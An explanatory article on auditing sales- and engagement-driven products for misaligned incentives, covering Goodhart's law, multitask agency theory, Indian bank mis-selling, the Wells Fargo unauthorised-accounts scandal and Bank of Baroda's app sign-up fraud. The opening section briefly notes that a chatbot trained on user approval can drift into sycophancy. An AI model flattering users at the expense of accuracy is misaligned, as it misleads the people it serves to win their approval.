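# Auditing Products Optimised for Engagement or Sales for Misaligned Incentives

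## How sales and engagement targets turn against customers

Firms commonly judge their staff, product teams and software by a few numbers, called target metrics, such as accounts opened, policies sold, minutes of use or thumbs-up ratings. Some target metrics count conversions, which happen when users take the step the seller wants, such as buying, subscribing or registering. Others measure engagement, or how much people use a product, which includes time spent, messages sent, clicks and return visits. Developers of AI models use a similar measure, the reward signal, which is the score a model is trained to increase. Some developers base that score partly on users' approval.

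A misaligned incentive is a reward that someone can earn by acts that leave the customer worse off. Under pressure from sales goals, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not authorised. Web designers can raise subscriptions with a dark pattern, an interface or message whose design steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. A chatbot trained on approval can drift into sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. One way to find such harm is an audit, a systematic check of conduct or outputs against a stated standard by someone whose own results are not at stake.

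### Why a useful metric stops being useful

Firms have good reasons to count sales. A head office cannot watch every seller, and it may take years to learn whether a customer got a suitable product. Sales figures are available daily, cost little to collect and allow comparison between branches. They are also usually informative at first. When sellers are under little pressure, most people who open an account want one, so a branch that opens more accounts is probably serving more people.

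That link between the count and the benefit depends on how staff behave, which changes once their pay depends on the count. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) discussed Britain's troubled attempt to run the monetary policy it had adopted in 1971, and observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers rely on it for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is probably too strong, since a target under mild pressure can stay informative for a long time. Audit scores can become targets too. Strathern was writing about the auditing of British universities, and she warned that audits also change the institutions they inspect.

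Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found extensive gaming in English hospitals after the government set a four-hour limit for emergency patients. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts their findings. Hospitals brought in extra emergency staff for the weeks of measurement and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere, which took effort away from patients the target did not cover. They also kept patients in ambulance queues until staff could see them within four hours. They put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, which changed only the figures.

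### The multitask argument

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) formally models how workers shift effort between tasks. In economics, a principal (here an employer) hires an agent (a worker) whose effort it cannot fully observe. In earlier models the worker mostly had one task, so the employer only had to weigh the extra effort that results-based pay encourages against the risk it puts on the worker. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the worker has several tasks, so pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them.

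Their leading illustration is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, but the argument carries over easily to a seller. Suppose the seller divides attention between selling, which the firm can count, and care, which it cannot. Care means explaining the product, checking that it suits the customer and sometimes advising against it. If both draw on the same limited attention, a higher commission makes each hour of care more costly to the seller, who gives less of it. For a worker who does not mind risk, the paper's formula for the best commission rate *a* reduces to:

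*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value to the firm of a little more selling effort, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more care. The fraction comes from the worker's cost of effort and is the amount of care lost per unit of selling gained. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra hour of selling is worth 90 to the firm, an extra hour of care is worth 120, and each extra hour of selling displaces 45 minutes of care. The best commission is 90 − 120 × 0.75 = 0, even if the firm can count sales perfectly. Risk aversion and noisy measurement further shrink any positive commission. The fraction becomes negative where the two tasks help each other, for instance because a seller who understands the customer also sells more easily, and the firm should then pay more for sales.

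The paper also proves a more extreme result, using the example of a home contractor. The job is worthless without some work that can't be measured, such as attention to detail, while timely completion can be measured. Any bonus for timeliness leads the contractor to put all effort into finishing on time, so a fixed fee is best. The proof assumes that effort is interchangeable between tasks and that people will do some work without a bonus, dividing it as the client asks. Real workers rarely abandon a task completely, but a bonus still shifts their effort toward the measured task.

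In this model, agents put less effort into the neglected task, but they don't invent sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss manipulation only briefly, noting that where an agent can waste resources on manipulating the measure, the best pay scheme balances that waste against the real work the scheme induces. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her class the answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating.

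### An invented example: a hundred sellers

In a hypothetical firm, each of 100 sellers must record 8 sales a day, but genuine demand supports only 5 per seller. We assume that extra effort cannot create demand and that every seller meets the target because the penalty for missing it is too severe. The firm then records 800 sales a day, but customers want only 500 of them, so 300 (37.5%) are unwanted. The table shows the results for different targets with demand held fixed.

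| Daily target per seller | Sales recorded | Wanted | Unwanted | Unwanted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 600 | 500 | 100 | 16.7% |
| 8 | 800 | 500 | 300 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

In every row the sellers have met their target, so the sales figures give management no reason to worry. Inspecting the paperwork may not help either, because the sellers fill it in. Management needs a measure that the sellers do not control. It could have someone outside the sales department phone randomly chosen customers and ask whether they wanted the product. With a target of 8, ten such calls would find at least one unwanted sale more than 99% of the time, provided customers answer frankly and know what they bought. Estimating the share of unwanted sales with any precision would take a few hundred calls.

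A firm can also track a counter-metric, a second measure that should worsen if staff meet their target by harming customers. The share of sales that customers cancel within a month is a natural choice. This measure fails if sellers can obstruct cancellations, because they would then control both numbers.

### Fraud, honest error and a reward that makes harm pay

The same 300 unwanted sales could have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. In individual fraud, a few people cheat for their own gain and would probably do so under most pay schemes, so an auditor would expect the harm to cluster around them and stop when they leave.

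Honest mistakes come from confusing forms, new products or untrained recruits. Some of them should also cost the seller money, such as when nobody records a sale the customer wanted. If nearly all the mistakes raise bonuses, honest error is a poor explanation.

When the incentive itself rewards staff for harming customers, ordinary staff in units that have no contact find similar shortcuts. Unwanted sales rise with the target and cluster just before a deadline or just above a bonus threshold. They continue after dismissals and fall when the firm removes the target. Removing a target may also reduce wanted sales, so the auditor should compare the share of sales that were unwanted, not the number. Firms also tend to retrain and dismiss staff when they change targets, which makes it hard to tell which measure caused any improvement. Removing the target in some branches before others would give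 much better evidence.

These causes often occur together. A bad incentive tempts many people and a minority go furthest, so proving one employee guilty does not rule out the pay scheme as a cause.

### Mis-selling at Indian banks in 2026

S C Murmu, deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and bank supervisor, spoke about mis-selling at a governance summit in Mumbai in November 2026. He argued that it usually starts with sales targets and variable pay schemes rather than at the branch counter. He advised institutions to "ask what your incentives actually reward: volumes or customer outcomes", according to Business Standard's *Mis-selling starts with sales targets, not branch counters* (2026). Mint (2026), which also covered the speech, reported that the concern centres on insurance, mutual funds and other third-party products that banks distribute.

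Murmu was giving a supervisor's judgement, and the public evidence for it is suggestive but incomplete. *Focus on consumers*, a Business Standard editorial, cites a study of bank branches in which staff preferentially pushed products with high commissions, as one would expect if the reward drives the harm. *The story behind mis-selling* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reports that complaints about unfair business practices in life insurance, mostly mis-selling, rose 14.3% to 26,667 in the 2024–25 financial year. But complaint counts can also rise because customers become more willing to complain, and they omit customers who have not yet noticed a problem. Pay is also not the only possible cause. In 2017 an earlier RBI deputy governor, S S Mundra, listed demanding targets and incentive-linked quotas alongside poor training and quick rotation of frontline staff, according to Mohan in *RBI's misselling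 proposals may reshape how retail game is played hereupon*.

Bandyopadhyay describes a bank branch manager who was 10 lakh (1 million) rupees short of an insurance target that would win him a foreign trip from the bank's insurance partner. He and an insurance agent who posed as bank staff persuaded a 71-year-old widow to cash in her fixed deposits and buy a life policy with an annual premium equal to the shortfall. Nobody assessed whether she could keep paying for five years. She discovered what she had bought when the second premium fell due, by which time the manager had been promoted and transferred. The branch and the insurer both refused to reverse the sale because she had signed the documents. She got her money back a day before a scheduled hearing with a senior finance ministry official.

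The match between the premium and the shortfall suggests that the target played a part, although the agent's impersonation also looks like plain fraud. A single anecdote cannot establish how common this is. The case also shows why an auditor should not accept signatures as proof that a customer wanted a product. In another speech that month, published by the RBI, Murmu contrasted "mindful consent" with "pseudo consent", in which borrowers sign everything without adequate information on what the papers contain.

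### The case for keeping targets

Sales and engagement often reflect value, because people mostly buy things they want and return to products they find useful. In a firm without targets, idle sellers go unnoticed, managers promote their favourites, and customers never hear of products that would benefit them. Bandyopadhyay puts Indian insurance premiums at 3.7% of GDP, roughly half the global average, so under-selling is a plausible worry even in a market with widespread complaints of mis-selling.

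The example of the hundred sellers assumed that the target produced no additional wanted sales. If the target of 8 instead raised wanted sales from 5 per seller to 6, it would produce 100 additional wanted sales along with 200 unwanted ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on the product, because a forgotten magazine subscription is a nuisance but an unwanted life insurance policy can use up a widow's savings.

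Some bankers think supervisors risk going too far. Dinesh Khara, former chairman of State Bank of India, told Mohan that his bank had dealt with mis-selling in 2019 and that extreme rules could damage the sale of insurance through banks. Shyam Srinivasan, former head of Federal Bank, said that mis-selling cases had fallen as controls improved, but he conceded that incentives drive behaviour and wanted rewards tied to quality. The RBI's final rules of June 2026 forbid outside providers from paying incentives to bank staff but let banks pay incentives to their own staff, provided the schemes do not encourage aggressive selling, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Issues Stricter Norms to Curb Mis-Selling of Financial Products*.

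Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports a similar compromise. Piece rates can work if the employer monitors quality carefully. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones.

Murmu maintains that customer protection and business growth reinforce each other. That may well be true for a bank over a decade, but it is much less true for a branch manager who collects the reward this year and has left before the customer complains.

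### Kinds of check

From January 2027 the RBI will require banks to seek customers' feedback within 30 days of a sale and to audit their digital platforms periodically, according to Business Standard's *RBI tightens norms on compulsory bundling of third party products* (2026). Firms, regulators and researchers have a wider set of checks to choose from:

- In an internal audit, a firm's own employees examine its records and conduct, preferably without reporting to the managers whose sales they inspect.
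- Reconfirmation means going back to customers after a sale or sign-up to ask whether they wanted and authorised it.
- Third-party verification puts the question earlier: a party other than the seller confirms the sale before it takes effect.
- Mystery shopping tests a seller with trained people who pose as ordinary customers.
- In a black-box audit, investigators test a system only through its inputs and outputs, without access to its code, training or internal data.
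- A/B records are the results a firm keeps from A/B tests, experiments that show randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare a metric; they can reveal what the firm knew about a design before it chose it.

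## Wells Fargo: sales goals and unauthorised accounts

Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran its more than 6,000 American branches, judged staff largely by how many products they sold. Thousands of employees broke the bank's rules to meet their sales goals, and many opened accounts that customers had not requested. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle the resulting investigations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. That month, its directors learned that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over sales practices in just over five years.

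The most detailed account is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, which Wells Fargo's independent directors published in April 2017. Their law firm, Shearman & Sterling, conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. More evidence about the bank's internal checks came from a 38-day hearing in a case that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought against three former executives.

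### Goals, rankings and the fear of dismissal

Carrie Tolstedt, who headed the Community Bank from 2007, and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, set the annual sales goals. Colleagues called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The goals rose most years, and the previous year's total already included many accounts that customers did not need. Regional leaders complained that exceeding that total required even more of these "junk" accounts.

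Head office passed the goals down to regions and branches and ranked managers against one another in daily and monthly "Motivator" reports. From 2003, the "Jump into January" campaign set higher daily targets for that month. Bankers listed friends and relatives as prospects, and often held back December accounts to count them in January. In Los Angeles, district managers in themed costumes formed two lines, and each manager ran between them to report sales on a whiteboard.

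Bonuses were fairly small. In early 2012 a banker could earn $250 a quarter for making about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 for 11 and $800 for 13. But after 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to the sales goals, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed them. Staff whom the bank investigated for misconduct often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. The directors acknowledged that these explanations might be partly self-serving, but found that other evidence supported them. An auditor who examined only the bonus scheme could therefore have missed the problem. Wells Fargo's own auditors did conclude that the design of the Community Bank's pay plans did not promote unethical behaviour.

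### From unwanted products to simulated funding

The mildest abuse was selling people things they did not need. According to one Arizona manager, district managers there taught branches to sell a customer several accounts on the same day by inventing a need for each one. The region rose from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study its methods. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts, an adult daughter with 18 and a husband with 21.

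Other staff opened checking and savings accounts, issued cards and enrolled people in online bill payment without their consent. Some told customers that a product was available only as part of a package, and some forged signatures.

Simulated funding made such an account look used. The bank wanted evidence that customers valued their new accounts, so it checked whether they had put money in. At one point a banker needed a deposit of $100 to receive credit for the sale. To meet this requirement, an employee could open a second account, with or without the customer's knowledge, and transfer $100 into it from the customer's first account. Some employees instead deposited their own money and withdrew it afterwards.

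Until 2015, managers believed that unauthorised accounts did customers no financial harm. They misunderstood how the bank's systems could sometimes take fees for an unauthorised account from a linked authorised one. They also gave little thought to the misuse of customers' personal information.

### The quality measure that became a target

Simulated funding defeated a check that had initially worked. The Community Bank tracked the Rolling Funding Rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. This was a sensible counter-metric because unwanted accounts tend to stay empty. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

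Senior managers saw the decline and tolerated it. They called unwanted or unused products "slippage" and treated some of it as a normal part of retailing. Many witnesses said Raphaelson considered it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. One of his staff worried that strict enforcement would make bankers attempt fewer sales.

From 2010, the bank tied district managers' bonuses to the measure, and they could lose part of their bonus if their rate fell below 85%. By the end of 2013, the measure also affected ordinary bankers' bonuses. The bank's head in Arizona told a district manager to stay above 87.5% but warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Some employees who used simulated funding said the quality thresholds had prompted it.

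The funding rate had risen above 95% by 2016. FTI Consulting, which analysed the data for the directors, found that suspected simulated funding declined steadily from late 2013 to July 2015, when its data ended. Better faking therefore probably doesn't fully explain the recovery, although the funding rate alone could not have shown this.

In 2012 the bank introduced a broader report card, which included customer signatures, activation rates, early closures and duplicate products. It detected unusual funding and changes to phone numbers in Los Angeles, which led to an investigation in September 2013. But the team that ran the report card belonged to the Community Bank and answered to its risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, who concentrated on catching offenders and did not press for changes to the sales model.

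Some employees also manipulated customer surveys. They entered false phone numbers, or their own email address in place of the customer's, to keep the bank from reaching people who might give a poor score. In one branch this led to the deletion of at least 192 phone numbers. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took the favourable survey results as evidence that Tolstedt was running the division well.

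### The 2004 warning and the ethics line

In August 2004, 12 years before the scandal broke, a manager in the bank's Internal Investigations group identified its cause in a report on "gaming", the manipulation of sales figures to earn pay or meet goals. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to a projected 223. The manager wrote that staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they fell short. Two other banks had greatly reduced such dismissals by changing their incentive schemes. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or dropping sales goals, and that it stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them.

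The chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and Community Bank managers received the report. The directors found no evidence that anyone passed it to more senior people. Four months later, a task force sent Tolstedt a memo about its work on gaming but left out the report's findings.

Complaints kept coming, some through the EthicsLine, which employees could call to report misconduct. FTI counted 288 allegations of sales misconduct in the second quarter of 2007 and 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Resulting dismissals and resignations rose from 61 to 447. Some cases concerned minor matters, such as which employee deserved credit for a referral, but the largest category was selling a product without the customer's consent.

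Investigators appear to have worked without interference from the sales side, but the bank made poor use of their results. The human resources department recorded a great deal of information but had no way to combine it. Employment lawyers mostly considered whether a dismissed employee might sue. In 2012 an internal project team told Tolstedt's managers to stop raising goals. The managers lowered the 2013 goals slightly, but they were still unachievable.

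### Why dismissing 1% of staff looked reassuring

By 2013 the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for sales violations, roughly 1% of its workforce. Stumpf inferred that the other 99% were behaving properly, and Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. The Wells Fargo directors pointed out that the 1% included only employees the bank had caught, and that the total share was higher because the bank dismissed another 1% each year.

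The number caught also depends on how many people a bank chooses to investigate. Some monitoring systems flag employees by percentile, so they select a fixed share of staff with the most extreme figures. In an invented example, a bank has 100,000 branch employees and investigates the 50 who are above the 99.95th percentile for suspicious transfers. If only 100 employees are cheating, it may catch half of them. If 20,000 are cheating, it still investigates 50 people and misses at least 99.7% of the cheats.

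The cut-off also rises as misconduct becomes more common. Three suspicious transfers in a month may put an employee in the top 0.05% where cheating is rare, but it may take thirty where cheating is common. A percentile rule is a reasonable way to find the worst offenders when investigators are scarce, but the bank can't tell from the number of people flagged how widespread the problem is. To measure that, it needs a fixed rule, such as reviewing every account whose first deposit came from the customer's other account and soon left again. It could also investigate a random sample of the employees it did not flag. In the invented example, a sample of 300 would include about 60 cheats.

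A pause in monitoring also made the bank's dismissal figures less reliable. In late 2013 senior executives became worried that the Community Bank was firing people without looking for an underlying cause, and it paused its proactive monitoring until early 2014. Dismissals and resignations peaked in the quarter when the pause began, so some of the later decline may be due to the reduced monitoring.

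### What the directors heard

Corporate Security, which included Internal Investigations, sent reports to the board's Audit and Examination Committee. Russ Anderson began challenging the wording of these reports in late 2011. When the head of Corporate Security wrote in 2012 that the data showed a worrying trend in sales integrity, Russ Anderson told him that his reporting made the problem sound "so much worse than ...".

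Management first listed sales practices for the board as a noteworthy risk in February 2014, after critical articles in the Los Angeles Times. A year later it lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, the board's Risk Committee asked how many people the whole Community Bank had dismissed. Russ Anderson disputed the investigators' figures, and management left the total out of its presentation. The presentation mentioned 230 dismissals, although the division had dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone. The audit committee did not receive accurate annual totals until May 2016.

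The directors conceded that they should have demanded more detailed plans from management. The OCC (2025), which supervised the bank, found that Russ Anderson had withheld information from its examiners in 2015 or given them false, incomplete or misleading answers.

### Internal audit stayed out of the branches

Between 2011 and 2016, Wells Fargo's internal auditors looked at several processes for detecting sales misconduct and generally rated them effective. They did not try to find out why staff were cheating.

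The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) explains how their plans missed the main problem. David Julian was the chief auditor, and Paul McLinko directed audits of the Community Bank. Both knew about the misconduct by 2013. In January of that year a subordinate told McLinko that sales integrity was the head of investigations' "#1 concern" and that he blamed much of it on goals and pressure. The OCC accepted that an audit of the sales-quality team gave adequate coverage for 2013, but found none for the next three years:

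- In 2014 the auditors examined telephone and online sales, but no audit covered the opening of accounts in branches. An audit of incentive pay did not ask whether the goals were reasonable.
- In 2015 they planned one audit that would have covered branch sales. In October they removed sales practices from it, although the OCC had criticised their limited oversight of the subject in June and the bank had promised a comprehensive approach.
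- In 2016 they planned further work on call centres, online sales and business banking. Their strategy document listed branch account opening as something the 2015 audit was covering.

As late as February 2016, Julian was still telling the audit committee that the 2015 audit would focus on account opening and sales practices. He testified that he did not learn until March that the audit's contents had changed. The committee had a plan with the right title and no easy way to discover the change.

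Julian argued that his department had spent 100,000 hours on sales practices in 2016 and had properly relied on "business monitoring", which meant following a unit's reports and meetings while its controls were changing. But McLinko himself testified that such monitoring did not test whether the controls worked. The OCC also objected that auditors who waited for controls to stop changing might never test them. This objection seems right for a risk the bank had ranked among its highest since early 2014. When the bank announced its settlements in September 2016, Julian wrote that he would like to say his staff had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did."

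### Counting suspect accounts

In 2015 the bank hired the accounting firm PwC to search its records for signs of simulated funding. PwC identified 1,534,280 checking and savings accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that fitted the pattern. The bank's settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, describes these as accounts that "may not have been authorized". Suspect credit cards brought the total to about 2.1 million. The Los Angeles Times described them as accounts that customers "never authorized", a stronger claim than the data support.

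Screens like this use records of how money moved to infer whether the customer agreed to the account. They can wrongly flag a savings account that a customer asked for, transferred $100 into and then forgot about. One of Raphaelson's staff called this the "bread-maker effect", after the appliance that people buy and never use. The screens can also miss an account that a banker opened without asking, if the customer later starts using it.

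PwC also identified accounts that had never received any money. FTI examined the histories of these accounts, which had either no transactions or no net deposits from the customer. The bank generally closed such accounts automatically within 60 to 90 days, and only 1.7% incurred fees that the bank did not reverse. FTI could not tell from the data which accounts customers had authorised.

PwC produced a second set of estimates in September 2017, covering more kinds of product over a different period. The OCC (2025), in its decision on Russ Anderson, cited these figures for January 2013 to September 2016:

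| Type of suspect account | Number |
|---|---|
| Checking and savings accounts with simulated funding | 1,018,866 |
| Credit cards | 643,948 |
| Online bill payment | 182,829 |
| Lines of credit | 72,980 |
| Total | 1,918,623 |

The OCC treated this as the best available estimate and called the accounts unauthorised, although it also said that PwC had looked for potential misconduct. The estimate excludes debit cards and several other abuses, such as false packaging and delayed account openings. Such totals grow whenever consultants add more months or products, so a larger later number doesn't necessarily mean that the misconduct had worsened. This total also can't be compared directly with the 2.1 million, because it covers different dates and products.

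The suspect accounts barely affected the bank's headline measure of success, the average number of products per household. Removing all the unfunded accounts, accounts with suspected simulated funding and suspect credit cards would have reduced it by at most 0.04 in any quarter, from about 6, so an outsider tracking that measure would not have noticed the problem.

### Asking the customer

Account records leave open whether customers agreed to their accounts. Asking customers to reconfirm addresses that question, although they may forget what they agreed to. For years the bank made little use of what customers could tell it. When it dismissed someone for sales violations, it did not routinely find out what had happened to the customers unless there was clear theft or a specific complaint. The Wells Fargo directors found that even after the 2013 newspaper articles, nobody adequately investigated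 how the misconduct might have harmed customers. According to the OCC, a later internal review found about 45,000 complaints from January 2014 to September 2015 that might have involved sales misconduct.

By April 2017 the bank was sending an automatic email soon after a customer opened a checking, savings or credit card account, to confirm that the customer had authorised it. It had also hired an outside firm to run mystery shopping. The email is an improvement because it reaches every new customer with a working address without waiting for a complaint. But bankers had previously replaced customers' email addresses with their own, so the confirmation may go to the seller if nobody else has checked the address the seller entered. If a customer ignores the email, the bank still has no confirmation that they authorised the account.

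### A few bad employees or the sales system

Wells Fargo's leaders long blamed individual employees. In May 2015 Stumpf wrote to a colleague that only around 1% of staff lost their jobs for gaming the system, and concluded, "This is not systemic." The directors' report instead blamed the sales model and the managers who defended it, above all Tolstedt. Her lawyers rejected its findings the day it appeared, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). She had declined to be interviewed on her lawyers' advice, so the directors' report does not include her explanation.

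The best evidence against the sales system is that account quality, as measured by the funding rate, fell as the goals became harder to meet. Unlike the number of dismissals, the funding rate did not depend on how hard investigators looked for misconduct. By August 2013, investigators also had cases in every region of the Community Bank. The recovery in account quality after 2013 is less informative because the bank eased its goals at about the same time as it increased training and scrutiny.

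Shearman & Sterling also read 1,341 files on employees who had been dismissed or had resigned. It deliberately included many managers and did not choose the files at random, so they cannot show how common each motive was. Only nine files contained an accusation that a district manager had explicitly ordered misconduct. This is consistent with goals and rankings causing most of the misconduct without direct orders from above branch level.

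Individual managers still mattered. Suspected simulated funding was most common in California and Arizona, where some regional leaders applied extreme pressure. Staff also took techniques with them when they moved. One East Coast branch manager had learned to present debit cards as part of an account while working on the West Coast. Because some staff had copied their colleagues, similar conduct in distant branches is weaker evidence of a common incentive than it first appears.

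Russ Anderson objected that the OCC had never established how much misconduct there was. The OCC replied that it did not need an exact number to find the problem widespread and systemic. It relied on PwC's estimates, the complaints, and testimony from many executives, including Stumpf, who by then agreed that the problem was systemic. The OCC's case is strong, because a few dishonest employees cannot plausibly account for thousands of dismissals over a decade, although they may account for some of the worst branches.

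Other critics thought the directors had been too lenient on themselves. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that their report largely ignored the board's central role. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called such inquiries nominally independent but "in-house". The "independent" directors were everyone on the board except the bank's president, according to the California State Assembly, and the four who oversaw the investigation included the chair of the Risk Committee. The directors' report is therefore more reliable on branches and sales goals than on the board's own conduct.

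### The penalties on the auditors

The OCC charged Julian and McLinko in January 2020, initially seeking $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko. In January 2025 the acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. He found that both had recklessly failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and to report it adequately to their superiors. He also found that Julian had left relevant risk events out of pay recommendations and that McLinko had not stayed independent of the division he audited. In a separate decision, Hsu fined Russ Anderson $10 million and banned her from banking.

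None of these penalties remained in place. The two auditors appealed to a federal court, and in April 2025 the OCC (2025) settled with them for $100,000 and $50,000, together less than 2% of the original sum, along with orders governing their future conduct. They did not admit the allegations, and McLinko's lawyer said that the agency settled once it faced having to make its case in federal court, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025).

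In November 2025 Russ Anderson signed an order that in effect replaced the January one, according to Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025). American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that she paid no fine. An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that the agency had still restricted her from working in banking, that she had lost millions of dollars in pay, and that all the agency's cases had been justified.

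The auditors settled, so the appeal court never decided whether their failures deserved such large penalties. The gap in the audit plans is much harder to dispute, because Julian had acknowledged in writing that the audits were not designed to examine the sales practices themselves.

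## Bank of Baroda: app sign-up targets and an audit by branch staff

Bank of Baroda, India's second-largest state-owned bank, gave its branches targets for signing customers up to bob World, its mobile banking app. Employees in several states told the journalist Hemant Gairola that they had met the targets by registering customers who had not asked for the app, often with phone numbers belonging to bank staff. When the central bank demanded an audit, employees from other branches carried it out, and some of the staff under suspicion allegedly fabricated the paperwork for it.

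Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative journalism group, published Gairola's two investigations in July and October 2023. He drew on internal emails, audit reports and accounts from anonymous employees. The documents are good evidence about shared phone numbers and missing forms. We mostly have the employees' word for what managers ordered and how staff prepared for the audit. The bank denied the claims, and Reuters had not verified them independently, according to NDTV's *Bank of Baroda Says RBI Lifted Ban From Adding Customers To Mobile*.

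### How staff registered customers without asking them

One officer in each branch had to bring at least 150 existing customers onto the app, according to Basu, in *Digital push minus customers' safety*. Few customers wanted to join, and regional offices reprimanded branches that fell behind, as The Wire's *RBI orders Bank of Baroda to suspend further customer onboarding* recounts. A whistleblower described the workaround, which appears in The Reporters' Collective's *This bank linked customer accounts to random mobile numbers*:

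1. Staff looked for accounts that had no phone number on record.
2. They linked each account to a number they could use, such as that of a colleague, a cleaner, a security guard or a relative.
3. They started the registration, and the bank sent a one-time passcode to that number.
4. They entered the passcode, which completed the sign-up without the customer.
5. They deregistered the customer from the app and used the same number for the next account.

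The passcode is meant to show that the person registering has the customer's phone, but once an employee had chosen which phone to link, it showed only that the employee had access to that phone.

Regional offices also sent branches lists of relatives who shared a phone number, so that staff could register several people by persuading one. If a willing customer had only a basic phone, staff put the customer's SIM card into the branch's tablet and registered the account there. An officer in Rajasthan said his branch ran a campaign to open zero-balance accounts for labourers and signed them up for the app at the same time, without their consent.

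An employee who had overseen the drive in one branch told Gairola that higher offices had suggested shortcuts by telephone. If so, there may be little written proof of who suggested them. But management did receive at least one written warning, an email from a retired executive who had visited many branches. The executive wrote that the pressure to activate the app was creating "almost a fraud-like situation", and that branch heads' phone numbers were being added to customers' accounts.

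### Why the bank's count rewarded this

The target counted registrations, and deregistering a customer afterwards did not count against the branch. If an employee uses one phone to register 50 accounts in turn, deregistering each before starting the next, the branch reports 50 registrations, but at most one of those customers is still on the app. *Bank of Baroda -- Customer Data Misused for App Registration*, a post on the Internet Freedom Foundation's forum, also criticises the method for raising downloads and sign-ups, which the bank used to judge the app's success, without adding active users.

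A count of active users, such as customers who logged in during the past month, would have been harder to fake. The bank's chief executive later said that each active user had a unique phone number. If the app enforced this, the employee in the example would have needed 50 working numbers and would have had to keep logging in on all of them. According to the retired executive, some branches did buy new SIM cards for sign-ups. A branch could therefore still have inflated the figure, but doing so would have taken much more money and effort.

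An even simpler check would have been to subtract deregistrations from registrations. Gairola asked the bank for both numbers under India's freedom of information law, but it refused, calling them a trade secret. The bank's press release at the app's launch had announced more than 5 million users in two weeks, but nobody outside the bank can tell from that figure how many had chosen to join.

### From a stranger's phone number to theft

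Deregistering customers from the app appears to have left their accounts linked to the stranger's phone. Whoever has the linked phone can change the online banking password, get a new bank card and empty the account. In July 2023 the journalists knew of no customer who had lost money this way.

The audit that followed found that 72 of the bank's agents had stolen about 2.24 million rupees (roughly $27,000) from 362 accounts in seven states in 2022, The Reporters' Collective reported. These agents, known as business correspondents, provide basic banking services, often in villages. Outlook Money's *Bank of Baroda scandal agents steal Rs 22 lakh from customer accounts* reports that they had linked their own phone numbers to customers' accounts, apparently under pressure to raise app registrations.

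One agent took 390,000 rupees. Six customers lost more than 100,000 rupees each, together over a quarter of the total, so the other 356 lost less than 5,000 on average. Even a loss that small could matter a great deal to villagers with zero-balance accounts. Many of the customers registered for mobile banking could not read and used a thumbprint as their signature. The true losses may be higher, since a customer whose account alerts go to the thief's phone is unlikely to notice a withdrawal.

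The agents who stole are responsible for the theft, which the target did not reward. But the target gave people a reason to attach their own phone numbers to other people's accounts, and gave the bank's managers a reason not to check closely whose numbers they were.

### An audit by colleagues

Routine audits covered a wide range of banking work but had not detected the practice in the whistleblower's branch. After the first article, the RBI demanded a thorough check of the app's registrations and their supporting documents, according to The Reporters' Collective. Bank of Baroda identified about 422,000 accounts that it suspected staff had registered improperly. In July and August 2023 it sent employees from other branches to look for documents such as the form requesting the app.

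According to audit reports from eight regions, auditors could not find sign-up forms for two-thirds of the accounts. They often found an employee's or agent's number linked to dozens of accounts. These findings come from the bank's own documents, but they cannot be extrapolated to the whole bank because the auditors were examining accounts already under suspicion and the eight regions may not be typical.

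Employees alleged that, just before and during the visits, staff went door to door to collect signatures, had some customers sign blank forms that staff then filled in, altered dates, and fabricated applications. One employee said he and his colleagues frightened villagers into signing by warning that the bank might close their accounts or that their government subsidies might stop. Employees also alleged that seniors told some auditors to "cooperate", and that those auditors approved forms branch staff had doctored in front of them.

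If these allegations are true, branch staff badly wanted to produce a form for every account, so a missing form is fairly strong evidence that the customer never signed one, although some forms may have been lost. A form that the auditors found is much weaker evidence of consent, because it might have been only a few days old. The share of accounts without proper consent could therefore be well above two-thirds in those regions.

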